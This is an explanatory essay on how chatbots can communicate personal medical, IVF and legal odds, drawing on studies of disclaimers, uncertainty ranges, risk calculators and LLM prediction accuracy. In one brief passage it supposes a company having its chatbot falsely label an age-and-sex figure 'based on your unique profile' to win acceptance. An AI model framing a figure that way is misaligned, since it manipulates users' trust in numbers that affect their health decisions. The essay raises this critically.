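> Out of 100 men aged 60 to 64 who don't smoke and don't take this drug, about 4 will have a heart attack in the next ten years and 96 won't. If all 100 took the drug, about 3 would have a heart attack and 97 wouldn't. Over the same ten years, the drug would cause serious bleeding in about 2 of the 100, but not in the other 98. These figures account for your age, sex and smoking, but not your blood pressure or cholesterol. If you have recent readings, they could change the numbers.

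## Telling the person that the figure may not fit

At the end of the rewritten answer about the heart drug, the man learns that his blood pressure and cholesterol could change the numbers. That is more useful than "everyone is different", but he still doesn't know whether his readings would raise or lower his 4%, or by how much. He might guess correctly that high blood pressure raises it, but someone with a less familiar condition may not be able to guess even the direction.

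The 8% risk of a serious complication for the man awaiting an operation came from an invented register of all such patients. Suppose he has diabetes, as 10% of those patients do, and that diabetes doubles the risk. A chatbot that gives him the 8% figure could warn him in several ways that it may not fit him.

| Kind of warning | Example | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "Individual results vary." | Nothing about himself |
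| Numerical range | "Your risk could be anywhere from 7% to 15%." | How far off the 8% could be, but not which end he is nearer |
| Named group | "This is the rate for all patients, with or without diabetes." | That the 8% isn't specific to people with diabetes |
| Missing feature and direction | "This figure doesn't account for your diabetes, which makes complications more likely." | That his own risk is probably above 8% |

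A general disclaimer that a figure may not fit the person is useless if a chatbot adds it to every answer, because it then appears as often when the figure fits as when it doesn't. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it gives the person no reason to change their estimate of how likely the figure is to fit them.

### How people respond to disclaimers and ranges

*Effects of Consumer Testimonials in Weight Loss, Dietary Supplement and Business Opportunity Advertisements* (Hastak and Mazis, 2004) reports a test of disclaimers in ads that feature satisfied customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, commissioned the test. In one part, 582 shoppers who had recently tried to lose weight read an ad for an invented programme called WeightGuard. In most versions, five customers said how many pounds they had lost, and some versions added a disclaimer in bold red type. The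 table shows how many shoppers then expected new users to lose an average of at least 20 pounds in three months.

| Disclaimer | Customers lost 24–36 pounds | Customers lost 48–72 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 87% |
| "Results not typical" | 66% | 83% |
| A few people's experiences, and "You are not likely to have similar results" | 64% | 81% |
| The average user loses about 10 pounds | 46% | 42% |

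Telling people that they probably wouldn't match the customers in the ad made almost no difference. Stating the average result worked much better, though more than 40% of shoppers still expected at least twice that average. In another version of the ad, the customers praised WeightGuard without giving numbers, and 50% of shoppers expected a loss of 20 pounds or more. So stating the average seems to have cancelled the effect of the customers' stories, but not the hopes people already had.

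Each version had only about 65 readers, so small differences between them mean little. But "Results not typical" also failed in nearly every comparison when Hastak and Mazis tested it in ads for a cholesterol supplement and a vending-machine business.

In 2009 the FTC stopped accepting "results not typical" as a sufficient disclaimer, according to Consumerist's *Diet Ads No Longer Able To Use "Results Not Typical"* (2009). An advertiser that presents an unusual result as typical now has to state what customers can generally expect. The FTC later brought a complaint over ads for Medifast diet meals. Most of the ads carried only "Results will vary" in small print or a rushed spoken version of it.

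A chatbot that writes "everyone is different" uses much the same disclaimer. The shoppers were judging customers' stories rather than statistics, so the size of the effect may differ for statistics. When a chatbot warns that its first number may be wrong, it should probably give a better one, or at least say whether the person's figure is likely to be higher or lower.

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust a chatbot. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat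 higher or lower. Two other topics, tigers in India and global temperature, gave similar results.

| Average score | No uncertainty stated | Range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Trust in the number | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The vague sentence lowered trust far more than the range did. One likely explanation is that the range went only about 5% either side of the unemployment estimate, while the sentence set no limits, so people who read it could imagine a much larger error. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and vague statements by 0.55. In another of their experiments, on the live BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no significant effect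 on trust.

The words "estimated" and "around" didn't reduce trust either, but only because people hardly noticed them. Participants who read "an estimated 116,000" found the number no more uncertain than those who read "116,000" did. So "around 8%" in a chatbot's answer shouldn't count as a warning.

People should trust a poor figure less, so preserving their trust isn't always desirable. In one experiment, the estimated fall in unemployment was 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Showing the range barely reduced trust in the number, even though the true fall could have been almost twice as large or close to zero. In another, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. People may need an explanation of the range, such as "your risk could be nearly twice this". These experiments were about national and global facts, and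 people may react differently to a figure about their own survival.

### Why a calculator leaves something out

Patients often notice a missing feature before anyone warns them about it. The University of Aberdeen's OPIS calculator estimates a woman's chance of having a baby over up to six cycles of IVF. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) analysed 62 feedback forms that 48 patients and 14 health professionals submitted between 2020 and 2024. All the professionals said they could understand the results, but 22% of the patients had difficulty.

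Apart from display problems, the most common complaint was that OPIS didn't account for something the patient considered important. One example was endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The developers had data on it but left it out because it wasn't a significant predictor of live birth. This wasn't explained in OPIS. One woman wrote that she had severe endometriosis and, since OPIS had no question about it, she assumed that her true chance was lower and that she shouldn't rely on the figure.

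She could still be partly right. A study can fail to detect a feature's effect, and a result for endometriosis in general may not show a difference among the most severe cases. But the feature's absence from the calculator is not evidence that her chance is lower.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also surveyed 11 people with experience of IVF and interviewed four of them. Only one raised the model's accuracy unprompted, but eight chose questions about its performance or data when they saw a list. Someone who asks why a calculator ignores her endometriosis may want to know whether she can trust the number, so a chatbot should answer both questions.

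The researchers suggest four reasons why a feature may be absent. The table adds an example and a suggested reply for each. The example about age is invented.

| Reason | Example | What the chatbot could say |
|---|---|---|
| The developers considered it, but it had no impact on the model | Endometriosis | "The developers had data on endometriosis, but it didn't help them predict live births. I wouldn't lower your figure just because you have it, though I don't know whether they looked at severe cases separately." |
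| Earlier studies had shown that it wasn't an important predictor | Past use of the contraceptive pill | "Earlier studies found that past use of the pill wasn't an important predictor, so I wouldn't change your figure because of it." |
| It affects the outcome, but the data include too few people like this person | Being 48 | "Age matters a lot, but the data include very few women of 48. Your figure is mostly a projection from younger women, so it could be well off." |
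| The model has no information about it, perhaps because nobody knew its effect at the time | Earlier IVF cycles | "This figure doesn't account for your two unsuccessful cycles. They probably make your chance lower, so I'll look for a calculator that includes them." |

The replies differ because the reasons affect the figure differently. Endometriosis and the pill are not good reasons to change the figure, while an unusual age makes it less certain. Unsuccessful cycles probably lower the chance, but for other unknown features the chatbot may have to say that nobody has measured the effect. If a chatbot can't find out why a feature is missing, it should admit that instead of picking the most reassuring reason.

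A woman in a lesbian relationship complained that OPIS includes a question about how long a couple has been trying to conceive, which didn't apply to her and her partner because they had gone straight to IVF. If she has no fertility problem, her chance may be higher than that of a woman her age who has tried for years. The chatbot should tell her this instead of entering a zero, which would hide the mismatch.

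### People who consider themselves exceptions

Patients can also reject a figure that already accounts for their circumstances. Scherer and colleagues (2013), in *Belief in numbers*, studied 690 women who used an online programme about drugs that reduce the risk of breast cancer. The programme calculated each woman's own risk, but nearly 20% didn't believe their numbers. The most common reason they gave was that the estimate didn't fully reflect their personal and family history.

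The programme had asked about both, as Fawcett (2013) points out in *1 in 5 women don't believe their breast cancer risk*. A third of the women cited a gut feeling that the number was too high or too low. The headline figure is also less certain because Fawcett gives the share who disagreed as 22% of the women who had misreported their risk, which would be a smaller share of all 690.

Half of the women received an explanation of how the programme had calculated their risk. These women were more likely to believe that the estimate was personalised, so listing the details a figure includes probably helps. But a list won't persuade everyone. *How do women at increased risk of breast cancer make sense of their risk?* describes three women who had no reason to doubt their above-average estimates but didn't see themselves as at increased risk. One of them, Bev, still put herself at two on a scale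 where the average was three.

More people seem to be optimistic than pessimistic about their own risk. *Women's knowledge and beliefs regarding breast cancer*, a UK survey, found that 17% of women thought they were less likely than others to develop breast cancer and 7% thought they were more likely. About a quarter of the optimistic group believed they were too old to get it, and the average age of these women was 76. Breast cancer generally becomes more common with age, so their risk over the next five years was probably higher than a younger woman's. But they had fewer years left in which to develop it, so whether their risk was lower depends on the period considered.

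A woman who wrongly thinks she is safe may refuse a drug that would help her, and one who wrongly thinks she is in danger may take a drug she doesn't need.

People's belief that they are different also affects how they see machines. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is special about a patient. The resistance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unusual, and it disappeared when the care was for someone else. That difference is hard to justify as a judgment about the AI, since other patients have peculiarities too.

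Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and found that people preferred a human only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. They clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better. This is a good reason for a chatbot to mention how well a calculator has predicted outcomes for similar patients.

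Resistance also disappeared when Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge described the AI's care as personalised. A company could exploit this by having its chatbot write "based on your unique profile" above a figure calculated only from age and sex. People might then accept the number more readily without having any better reason to.

Some objections to a risk figure are sound. In *To Trust or Not to Trust Your Breast Cancer Risk Calculation* (Glasgow, 2023), Scherer suggests that Black women may reasonably doubt a calculator whose makers had little data on women like them. She also thinks it makes sense to question a number that differs sharply from what someone had reason to believe. Some of women's reasons for doubting a figure may deserve more attention than researchers expect. Breast cancer in a father or brother can point to an inherited mutation and is a recognised reason to consider genetic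 testing, so Scherer was too sweeping when she told Fawcett that cancer in male relatives doesn't raise a woman's risk.

### When a mismatch is worth mentioning

A caveat can therefore correct a bad figure or give someone an excuse to ignore a good one. A chatbot could guard against the second by mentioning a mismatch only when it passes three tests:

1. The figure doesn't already account for the feature, either directly or through something closely related to it.
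2. There is evidence that the feature changes this outcome, beyond a feeling that it ought to.
3. The change could alter the person's decision. If they have no decision to make, it should be large enough to change the number they will remember, such as from 8 in 100 to 12 in 100.

Indirect evidence can justify a warning if the danger is serious. A surgical patient who takes a blood thinner should hear that the drug could raise his risk of bleeding, even if nobody has studied it in his exact operation.

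The third test depends on how common the feature is. If a risk factor multiplies the risk by *r* and a share *s* of the group has it, then:

Risk without the factor = group's rate / (1 + *s* × (*r* − 1))

The risk for someone with the factor is *r* times that. The table shows this for a group with an overall rate of 8% and a factor that doubles the risk.

| Share of the group with the risk factor | Risk with it | Risk without it |
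|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 10.7% | 5.3% |

If 10% of the patients behind a published risk of 8% have diabetes, it is important to tell a man who has it that his risk is nearly twice that rate. The caveat is hardly worth mentioning to a man without diabetes, because most of those patients didn't have it either, so his risk is less than one percentage point below 8%.

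This explains why people so easily overestimate how much a good sign lowers their own risk. In the UK survey, 47% of the women who thought they were at lower risk said it was because they had no family history of breast cancer. Having no family history does lower a woman's risk, but most women have no close relative with the disease, so the average already largely describes women like them.

Users who dislike a figure may also mention only the facts in their favor. Even if the chatbot adjusts correctly for each one, the final estimate might be far too optimistic, so it should ask about the main factors that could raise the risk before adjusting the figure.

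### A range, a direction or no number

If the chatbot has evidence on the size of a mismatch, it should adjust the figure and give a range. The range should cover more than the chance variation in a sample, because reasonable models of ovarian tumours gave estimates for the same patient that differed by 39 percentage points on average. Teigen describes a "congruence principle" from earlier research, which holds that an estimate should be only as precise as current knowledge allows. If the doubling came from one small study, "14.5%" would be too precise, and "somewhere between 10 and 20 in 100" would better reflect what is known.

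Sometimes the evidence shows whether a feature raises or lowers a person's chances, but not by how much. The chatbot should then give the published figure and the direction, as in "the rate for all patients is 8%, and yours is probably higher". This can still mislead if it gives only one limit. Teigen notes that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, while "less than 200" suggests a shortfall, though both are true of 150 people. Similarly, "less than 40%" sounds discouraging and "more than 20%" sounds hopeful. If the chatbot can defend both limits, it should give both.

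The model should give no number when any number would be close to a guess. One example is a patient taking two drugs that nobody has studied together. Another is a published rate that no longer applies, like the death rates from trials of covid antibodies that stopped working against a new variant. The model should also leave the number out if its range runs from 10% to 90%, unless the person's decision depends on a threshold below 10% or above 90%.

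A chatbot that declines to give a number should still offer what help it can. It can tell a patient taking two drugs what each does alone, what signs of trouble to watch for and which specialist might know more. It should also explain that the evidence is missing, so that the person doesn't take the lack of a number as bad news. The chatbot shouldn't withhold a figure from someone who has asked for it just because it is frightening, although it can check first that they want it.

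Some doctors avoid numbers. A family physician in Chicago told American Medical News (2013) that he finds risk numbers confusing for patients, so he describes their risk as high or low. This is understandable in a short appointment, but "high" and "low" leave patients with the same problem as "rare" and "common".

Too much hedging can also do harm. Suppose the man with diabetes reads that 8% is only an estimate, that every patient is different, that many factors affect recovery, that diabetes raises the risk and that he should talk to his surgeon. Only the fourth caveat would change his number, and he may miss it among the others. Many users of OPIS overlooked its definition of an IVF "cycle" or found it unclear, even though they needed it to read the graph. Vague caveats can also make a solid figure seem much weaker than it is, as the unemployment experiment showed. Someone who already wants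 to reject the figure may then feel justified in doing so.

One or two caveats that pass the tests should usually be enough. If five pass, the chatbot is probably using a figure for the wrong group and should look for a better one instead of adding five warnings.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 18 update to its Model Spec, the rules it publishes for how its models should behave. The update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification could apply to a patient who asks for her odds "given that endometriosis halves my chances". The model should question whether endometriosis does halve her chances before it calculates anything.

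The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" and stating assumptions among the guidelines in an earlier version of the Model Spec. The guideline on assumptions is probably more useful for personal odds. A chatbot could express uncertainty by writing "results vary", but to state its assumptions it would have to tell the man that his 8% covers patients with and without diabetes.

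*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, includes being "calibrated" in a list of honesty properties that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Anthropic also tells the model never to treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice", because failing to provide useful information has downsides. This counts against refusing to give a number just to avoid being wrong.

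Calibration alone isn't enough for the man with diabetes, because giving every patient on the register 8% would be calibrated overall but understate his risk by almost half. For questions like his, developers could add a more specific rule that the answer should include the most important known feature the figure leaves out and whether it would raise or lower the number.

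## A fertility question worked from start to finish

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman in England asks a chatbot, "What are my chances with IVF?" She and her husband have been trying for a baby for three years, doctors have found no cause, and she has had one failed cycle. The many official figures that seem to fit her question measure different things.

### What counts as success, and as a cycle

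She wants a baby, so a pregnancy rate would overstate her chance of success. *Fertility treatment 2023* (HFEA, 2025), from the UK's fertility regulator, reports a pregnancy rate of 41% and a birth rate of 35% per embryo transferred, for fresh transfers to patients aged 18 to 34. Miscarriage explains much of the gap, but some may come from incomplete records. The birth rate excludes pregnancies whose outcomes clinics hadn't yet reported but includes failed transfers, which makes it too low.

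The chatbot also has to ask what she means by a failed cycle, because the term has no standard definition. HFEA's *Quality and methodology report* (2026) counts each embryo transfer as a cycle, so using a frozen embryo later starts a new one. Researchers often count a "complete cycle" instead, which is one egg collection and every fresh or frozen transfer that follows from it.

Suppose she replies that doctors collected nine eggs and got two usable embryos. They transferred one fresh and the other later, after freezing it, and neither led to a pregnancy. She has had two cycles by the regulator's count but only one complete cycle. Because she has no frozen embryos left, she needs a rate that starts from a new egg collection, not the rate for a transfer.

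### Finding the rate for a new egg collection

The birth rate per embryo transferred is the easiest official figure to find, but it is the wrong one for her because her next egg collection might produce no embryos, or it might produce three and give her three chances. In HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), that rate is 38% for patients aged 18 to 34, compared with 30% for all ages and 8% at 43 to 44. These are preliminary figures for women using their own eggs.

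US data show how much this matters. The table uses figures from SART's *National Summary Report 2023* (2025), as summarized by RRM Academy, which promotes an alternative to IVF. SART is the main association of US fertility clinics. The first row is calculated from the second row and the share of egg collections that led to no transfer.

| Measure | Under 35 | Over 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Births from the first transfer, per woman who had one | 54% | 18% |
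| Births from the first transfer, per planned egg collection | 39.4% | 3.7% |
| Births from all transfers, per planned egg collection | 53.2% | 4.1% |
| New patients who had a birth | 68.2% | 7.5% |

The first two rows count the same births. They differ because 26.4% of planned collections in the younger group, and 79.0% in the older group, led to no transfer. Doctors got no eggs in 4.7% of planned collections for women under 35 and 14.8% for women over 40, according to CDC's *2021 National ART Summary*. Other women had no usable embryos or hadn't yet used the ones they froze. A woman over 42 who hears "18%" before starting treatment could easily think her chance is four times what it is.

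A chatbot searching for US rates could also make two other mistakes:

- **Using an early count.** Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) gives 43.1% per planned egg collection for women under 35 in 2022. That was a preliminary figure, and it is probably lower than the 53.2% for 2023 mainly because many women still had frozen embryos to use.
- **Dividing the national totals.** ASRM (2026) reports 449,772 cycles and 97,549 with a live birth in 2024, which gives 22%. But that mixes all ages and probably includes women who were only freezing eggs.

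The UK has four measures of its own. HFEA's *Choose a Fertility Clinic Consultation* (2025) asked which one clinics' pages should show first. The replies, which HFEA (2025) summarises, showed only slight preferences. The regulator chose two, and the one that fits her is births per egg collection. HFEA's *Assumptions and Methodology for CaFC success rates* (2025) defines it as:

Births per egg collection = collections that led to a birth from a transfer within 24 months / all qualifying collections

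Twins count as one birth, and later births from the same egg collection don't count. A collection that produces no eggs still counts as a failure. But if a woman freezes all her embryos and has none transferred within 24 months, the calculation usually excludes her collection, which probably raises the rate slightly.

Vero's *Best IVF success rates in the UK*, a website that ranks clinics using the regulator's data, gives a national average of 41% for women under 38 and 19% for older women. The chatbot should check these figures against the regulator's clinic pages. It should not confuse the 41% average with the pregnancy rate per fresh embryo, which is also 41%.

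She also belongs to other groups with their own rates. Among patients aged 18 to 37, the birth rate per embryo was 35% in opposite-sex couples and 42% in female same-sex couples, many of whom have no fertility problem. It was 36% for White patients and 30% for Black and Asian patients, a gap that HFEA says its data can't explain. If she is Black, the official rates per embryo that apply to her are 38% for her age, 35% for her type of couple and 30% for her ethnicity, but none of them is specific to patients who share all three characteristics.

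### What one failed cycle changes

Women of the same age can have very different chances of having a baby through IVF, and those with the best chances tend to succeed first. Suppose 2,000 women start IVF. Half have a 50% chance in each cycle and half have a 10% chance, but nobody knows which group any woman is in. Each woman continues until she has a baby or has completed three cycles.

| Cycle | Women starting | Births, women with a 50% chance | Births, women with a 10% chance | Birth rate |
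|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 30% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 250 | 90 | 24% |
| 3 | 1,060 | 125 | 81 | 19% |

The rate falls although no woman's own chance has changed. After the first cycle, only 500 of the 1,400 women left have the 50% chance. After three cycles, 1,146 of the 2,000 women (57%) have had a baby. Someone who knew only the first-cycle rate and applied it to all three cycles would have expected 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

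The error is larger for a woman who has already failed once. Her chance over the next two cycles is 546 in 1,400, or 39%, whereas repeating the 30% gives 51%. The size of the drop depends on how much women's own chances vary:

Rate after one failure = first-cycle rate − variance of women's chances / (1 − first-cycle rate)

In the example, each woman's chance is 20 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The formula gives 0.30 − 0.04/0.70, or about 24%.

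Taking the full six points off the real 41% would count much of the effect of failure twice, because that figure covers every egg collection in a year, including those of women who have failed before. The invented women had 1,146 births in 4,460 cycles, an average of 26%, which is already close to the second-cycle rate of 24%.

If the chance of success varies between women with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 points, half of those who fail stop after each attempt, and nobody has more than three collections, then an average of 41% implies a rate of very roughly 36% to 40% for women on their second collection. The assumed variation is reasonable, because a calibrated model with an AUC of 0.7, which is typical for IVF, would give estimates with a standard deviation of about 17 points around that average.

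Published totals also depend on how many women stop treatment. Shao, Ghinis and colleagues (2026) note in *Discrete time survival analysis machine learning models for IVF prognosis* that around half of Belgian couples give up after two failed cycles, even though the state helps pay for six. If half of the invented women whose first two cycles failed also stopped, 52% of the original 2,000 would have a baby instead of 57%, but the third-cycle rate for those who continued would still be 19%. This may be why Medianet (2023) says that Australian women aged 30 to 34 have "at least" a 67.8% chance of a birth after three complete cycles. That total isn't the English woman's chance either, since it includes everyone who succeeded in their first cycle.

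### What an old calculator can add

The OPIS calculator would use her diagnosis and her three years of trying to conceive. Its other inputs include her age, any earlier pregnancy, problems with ovulation or the fallopian tubes, and whether the clinic will inject sperm into the eggs. Users complained that it ignored endometriosis. The calculator uses a model that David McLernon and colleagues built from UK records of 113,873 women who had IVF between 1999 and 2008.

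For each complete cycle up to the sixth, the model estimates the chance of a birth among women who haven't yet had one. It combines those chances, *h*, like this:

Chance of a baby within *n* cycles = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ)

The model has a separate estimate for each cycle, so it doesn't depend on the first-cycle rate repeating. Sivaprasad and colleagues report that its c-index, which measures how well it ranks women, is 0.73.

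The version for new patients isn't meant for someone who has already had a cycle. If she entered her details, the curve would start with her first cycle, which is already over. A chatbot could roughly estimate her chance in the second cycle from two points on the curve. If the curve showed 35% after one cycle and 52% after two (invented numbers), her chance in the second would be (52 − 35) / (100 − 35), or 26%. This estimate would still ignore how her eggs and embryos developed last time.

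The age of the data is a bigger problem. Researchers have tested the model on patients treated up to 2016, but treatment has kept changing. The birth rate per embryo rose from 20% in 2014 to 30% in 2024, and frozen transfers doubled from 24% to 48% of IVF cycles. So the model's estimates are probably too low now, although its ranking of women may have held up better.

Correcting the model's estimates properly requires comparing them with recent results for complete cycles. Raising them by half because the birth rate per embryo rose from 20% to 30% would be wrong, since clinics now transfer fewer embryos at a time. They transferred a single embryo in about 10% of cycles in the early 2000s, compared with 84% in 2024. Two embryos with a 20% chance each give a 36% chance of at least one birth if they are independent, which is better than one embryo at 30%. The rate per embryo can therefore rise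 by half while the chance of a birth from each transfer falls.

### Her clinic's figures or national ones

She may prefer her own clinic's success rate, but HFEA's *Choose a fertility clinic* warns patients that clinic rates "can't tell you how likely you are to have a baby". Differences between clinics mostly reflect the patients they treat, and the rates are often based on small numbers. In NHS Grampian's *AFC Treatment Results* (2026), the birth rate per fresh embryo was 33% for women under 35 and 46% for women aged 35 to 37. This difference doesn't show that waiting improves a woman's chances. An earlier sheet, NHS Grampian's *Live birth rate and pregnancy rates*, shows only 79 fresh transfers in the older group, 33 of which led to a pregnancy. The regulator shows uncertainty with a 99.8% interval, which for that pregnancy rate would run from 26% to 59%.

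A prediction model fitted to one clinic's patients is more useful than the clinic's average because it accounts for differences between those patients. It can include laboratory details that national registers lack, but it is based on far fewer patients than a national model. Researchers disagree about whether clinic models predict better than national ones, and many of those making the comparison have a model of their own.

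*Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (Chang, 2026) summarises a study of 4,635 patients at six US centres. The clinic-specific models scored 0.75 and the national SART model 0.69 at picking out women who went on to have a baby. Some of the study's authors were affiliated with Univfy, which developed the clinic models. The study also highlights that these models raised the estimated chance of having a baby to at least 50% for 23% of patients. Higher estimates may encourage more people to pay for treatment, so Univfy has an interest in that result as well as in the score. The estimates may still be right, but the study looked back at past patients, and nobody has yet tested how using the models affects care. Chang nevertheless recommends Univfy's report for all clinics.

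Shao and colleagues built models from 1,429 couples at a hospital in Leuven and tested them on 613 couples who started treatment there later. The best model had an AUC of 0.69 before treatment and 0.82 after a first cycle. It beat refitted versions of McLernon's models, but the comparison was uneven because the hospital's data lacked several inputs that McLernon's models originally used, such as whether a woman had given birth before. Shao and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest.

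The improvement after a first cycle matters more for the woman in England. The most important feature at that stage was the share of fertilised eggs that became usable embryos. Her clinic knows that share, and it may be a better guide to her chances than the fact that the cycle failed.

Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, reviewed 48 studies and rated 47 as having a high or unclear risk of bias. On the same data, the best machine-learning models beat ordinary logistic regression by only 0.056 in AUC on average. Only four studies checked the calibration slope, which shows whether estimates are too extreme. The reviewers found that the lasting gains came from adjusting models to local results and matching them to the stage of treatment. Three of the reviewers had built a model themselves, which they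 excluded from the review.

That suggests a compromise in which a clinic starts with a national model and corrects it with data from its own recent patients. If the woman's clinic offers her a personal estimate, she should ask who made the model and how well its predictions matched the results of later patients.

### Asking a chatbot for its own estimate

A chatbot could skip all this and estimate her chance from her description. In *Study of comparative performance of general-purpose LLM-based systems in predicting IVF outcomes*, Dinç, Öz and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on 1,473 IVF cycles at a Turkish university hospital, each from a different patient. The chatbots read a short summary of each case, with details such as age, hormone levels and sperm count, then estimated the chance of a clinical pregnancy. The last row of the table shows the result of giving every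 patient the hospital's overall rate, 21.8%, and therefore always predicting "no".

| Method | AUC | Correct yes-or-no predictions | Squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.711 | 78.3% | 0.166 |
| ChatGPT | 0.690 | 72.4% | 0.212 |
| DeepSeek | 0.676 | 68.0% | 0.208 |
| 21.8% for everyone | 0.5 | 78.2% | 0.170 |

Gemini's yes-or-no predictions were right for one more patient than always saying "no" would have been. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did worse than that, and their percentages were less accurate than giving every patient the overall rate. Dinç and colleagues report that ChatGPT had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.305, but predicting a zero chance for every woman would have given an error of 0.218.

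All three chatbots ranked patients better than chance, so their predictions contained some useful information about who tends to succeed. The comparison also unfairly favored the overall rate, which the hospital could calculate only after the results were in. But a clinic usually knows its rate from previous years, and a chatbot that started from that rate might do much better than these did. The study doesn't name the model versions, and newer ones may be more accurate. It also measured pregnancy, because records of births were incomplete, so it doesn't show how well chatbots predict a birth, the outcome this woman cares about.

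### The finished answer

The best starting point is the UK rate per egg collection, lowered slightly for her failed cycle. The rough calculation gave 36% to 40%, but that range allows only for hidden differences between women. It leaves out her three years of trying, which may lower her chance, and the fact that she is younger than some of the women in the under-38 group, which may raise it. A wider range is more honest:

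> Among women under 38 in the UK who use their own eggs, about 41 in 100 egg collections lead to a birth within two years. Your first collection didn't lead to a baby, so your chance from the next one is probably a little below that average. I roughly estimate it at 30 to 45 in 100. I based this on the national figure, not a tested calculator, and the biggest thing it leaves out is how your embryos developed last time. Your clinic can tell you whether two usable embryos from nine eggs was low for your age, which could change your chances.

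She may reply that she has seen a clinic with a 64% success rate, the figure for the top clinic in Vero's ranking. The chatbot should explain that this clinic may treat patients with better chances than hers, and that the highest of 84 rates is probably partly due to luck. If she then asks about having two more collections, it should give the 56% to 63% that follows from the assumptions behind the rough calculation, rather than apply the 41% twice to get 65%. Even that range holds only if she is willing and able to go through both.

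## Legal and financial odds

A woman in England loses her job and asks a chatbot whether she would win a claim for unfair dismissal. Her question is harder to answer than the one about IVF, partly because researchers have tested medical calculators on thousands of patients but have tested few tools for ordinary lawsuits that thoroughly. Her result also depends on other people's decisions. Her employer might offer money, hire a better lawyer or refuse to negotiate, based partly on a guess about her chances. Published win rates cover only disputes that reached a decision.

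Lawyers struggle with these forecasts too. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which litigants and their lawyers tended to be overconfident about their own cases.

### Why win rates at trial mislead

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and they go to trial only if no settlement would leave both of them better off. That happens when:

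Plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (total cost of trial − total cost of settling) / amount at stake

Suppose £100,000 is at stake, and each side would spend £20,000 on a trial or £5,000 on settling. For the case to go to trial, the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning has to be more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's estimate of it. If she puts it at 70% and he puts it at 60%, she should accept anything above £55,000 and he should pay up to £75,000, so they can settle. If she puts it at 80% and he puts it at 40%, she wants at least £65,000 and he will pay no more than £55,000, so they go to court.

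*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains why gaps this wide are more likely in close cases. Each side judges the facts with some error. A plaintiff who thinks the facts fall exactly on the legal line gives herself a 50% chance of winning, and a defendant whose reading is one standard deviation less favourable to her gives her 16%. If both think the defendant's conduct was well within the law, the same difference in their readings might produce estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, which are close enough that they settle.

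Selection can also favour one side. A doctor accused of negligence may know better than the patient whether he made a mistake, and if he did, he has a good reason to settle. The table shows both patterns with 1,000 invented claims. For simplicity, every claim that doesn't go to trial settles.

| Claims | Number | Chance of winning at trial | Trials if close cases go to court | Trials if defendants settle cases they expect to lose |
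|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 90% | 20 | 20 |
| Close | 300 | 50% | 120 | 30 |
| Weak | 200 | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 62% | 150 | 150 |
| Plaintiff wins | | | 79 (53%) | 43 (29%) |

If courts heard all 1,000 claims, plaintiffs would win 62% of them. The win rate at trial is 53% or 29%, depending only on which claims settle, but someone with a strong claim has a 90% chance of winning in either case. Neither trial rate measures how many people get paid. When the rate is 53%, 929 of the 1,000 claimants receive something, and when it is 29%, 893 do, though some of the settlements would be small.

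Disputes can show strong selection. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that didn't involve one. But a study of New York City cases found that settlements closely matched what plaintiffs could expect from a trial, which suggests little or no selection. So a chatbot can't correct a trial win rate for selection by a standard amount.

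A language model shouldn't fall back on 50% as a plaintiff's chance of winning at trial either, because nearly all the studies that have checked found a different win rate. Priest and Klein predicted that the rate would approach 50% as both sides became better at predicting trials, provided they had equal amounts at stake. They thought US cases were close to that limit because only about 1% reached trial, and they assumed the rest settled. But judges end many cases before trial, and Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds.

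### A smuggler's seven earlier trips

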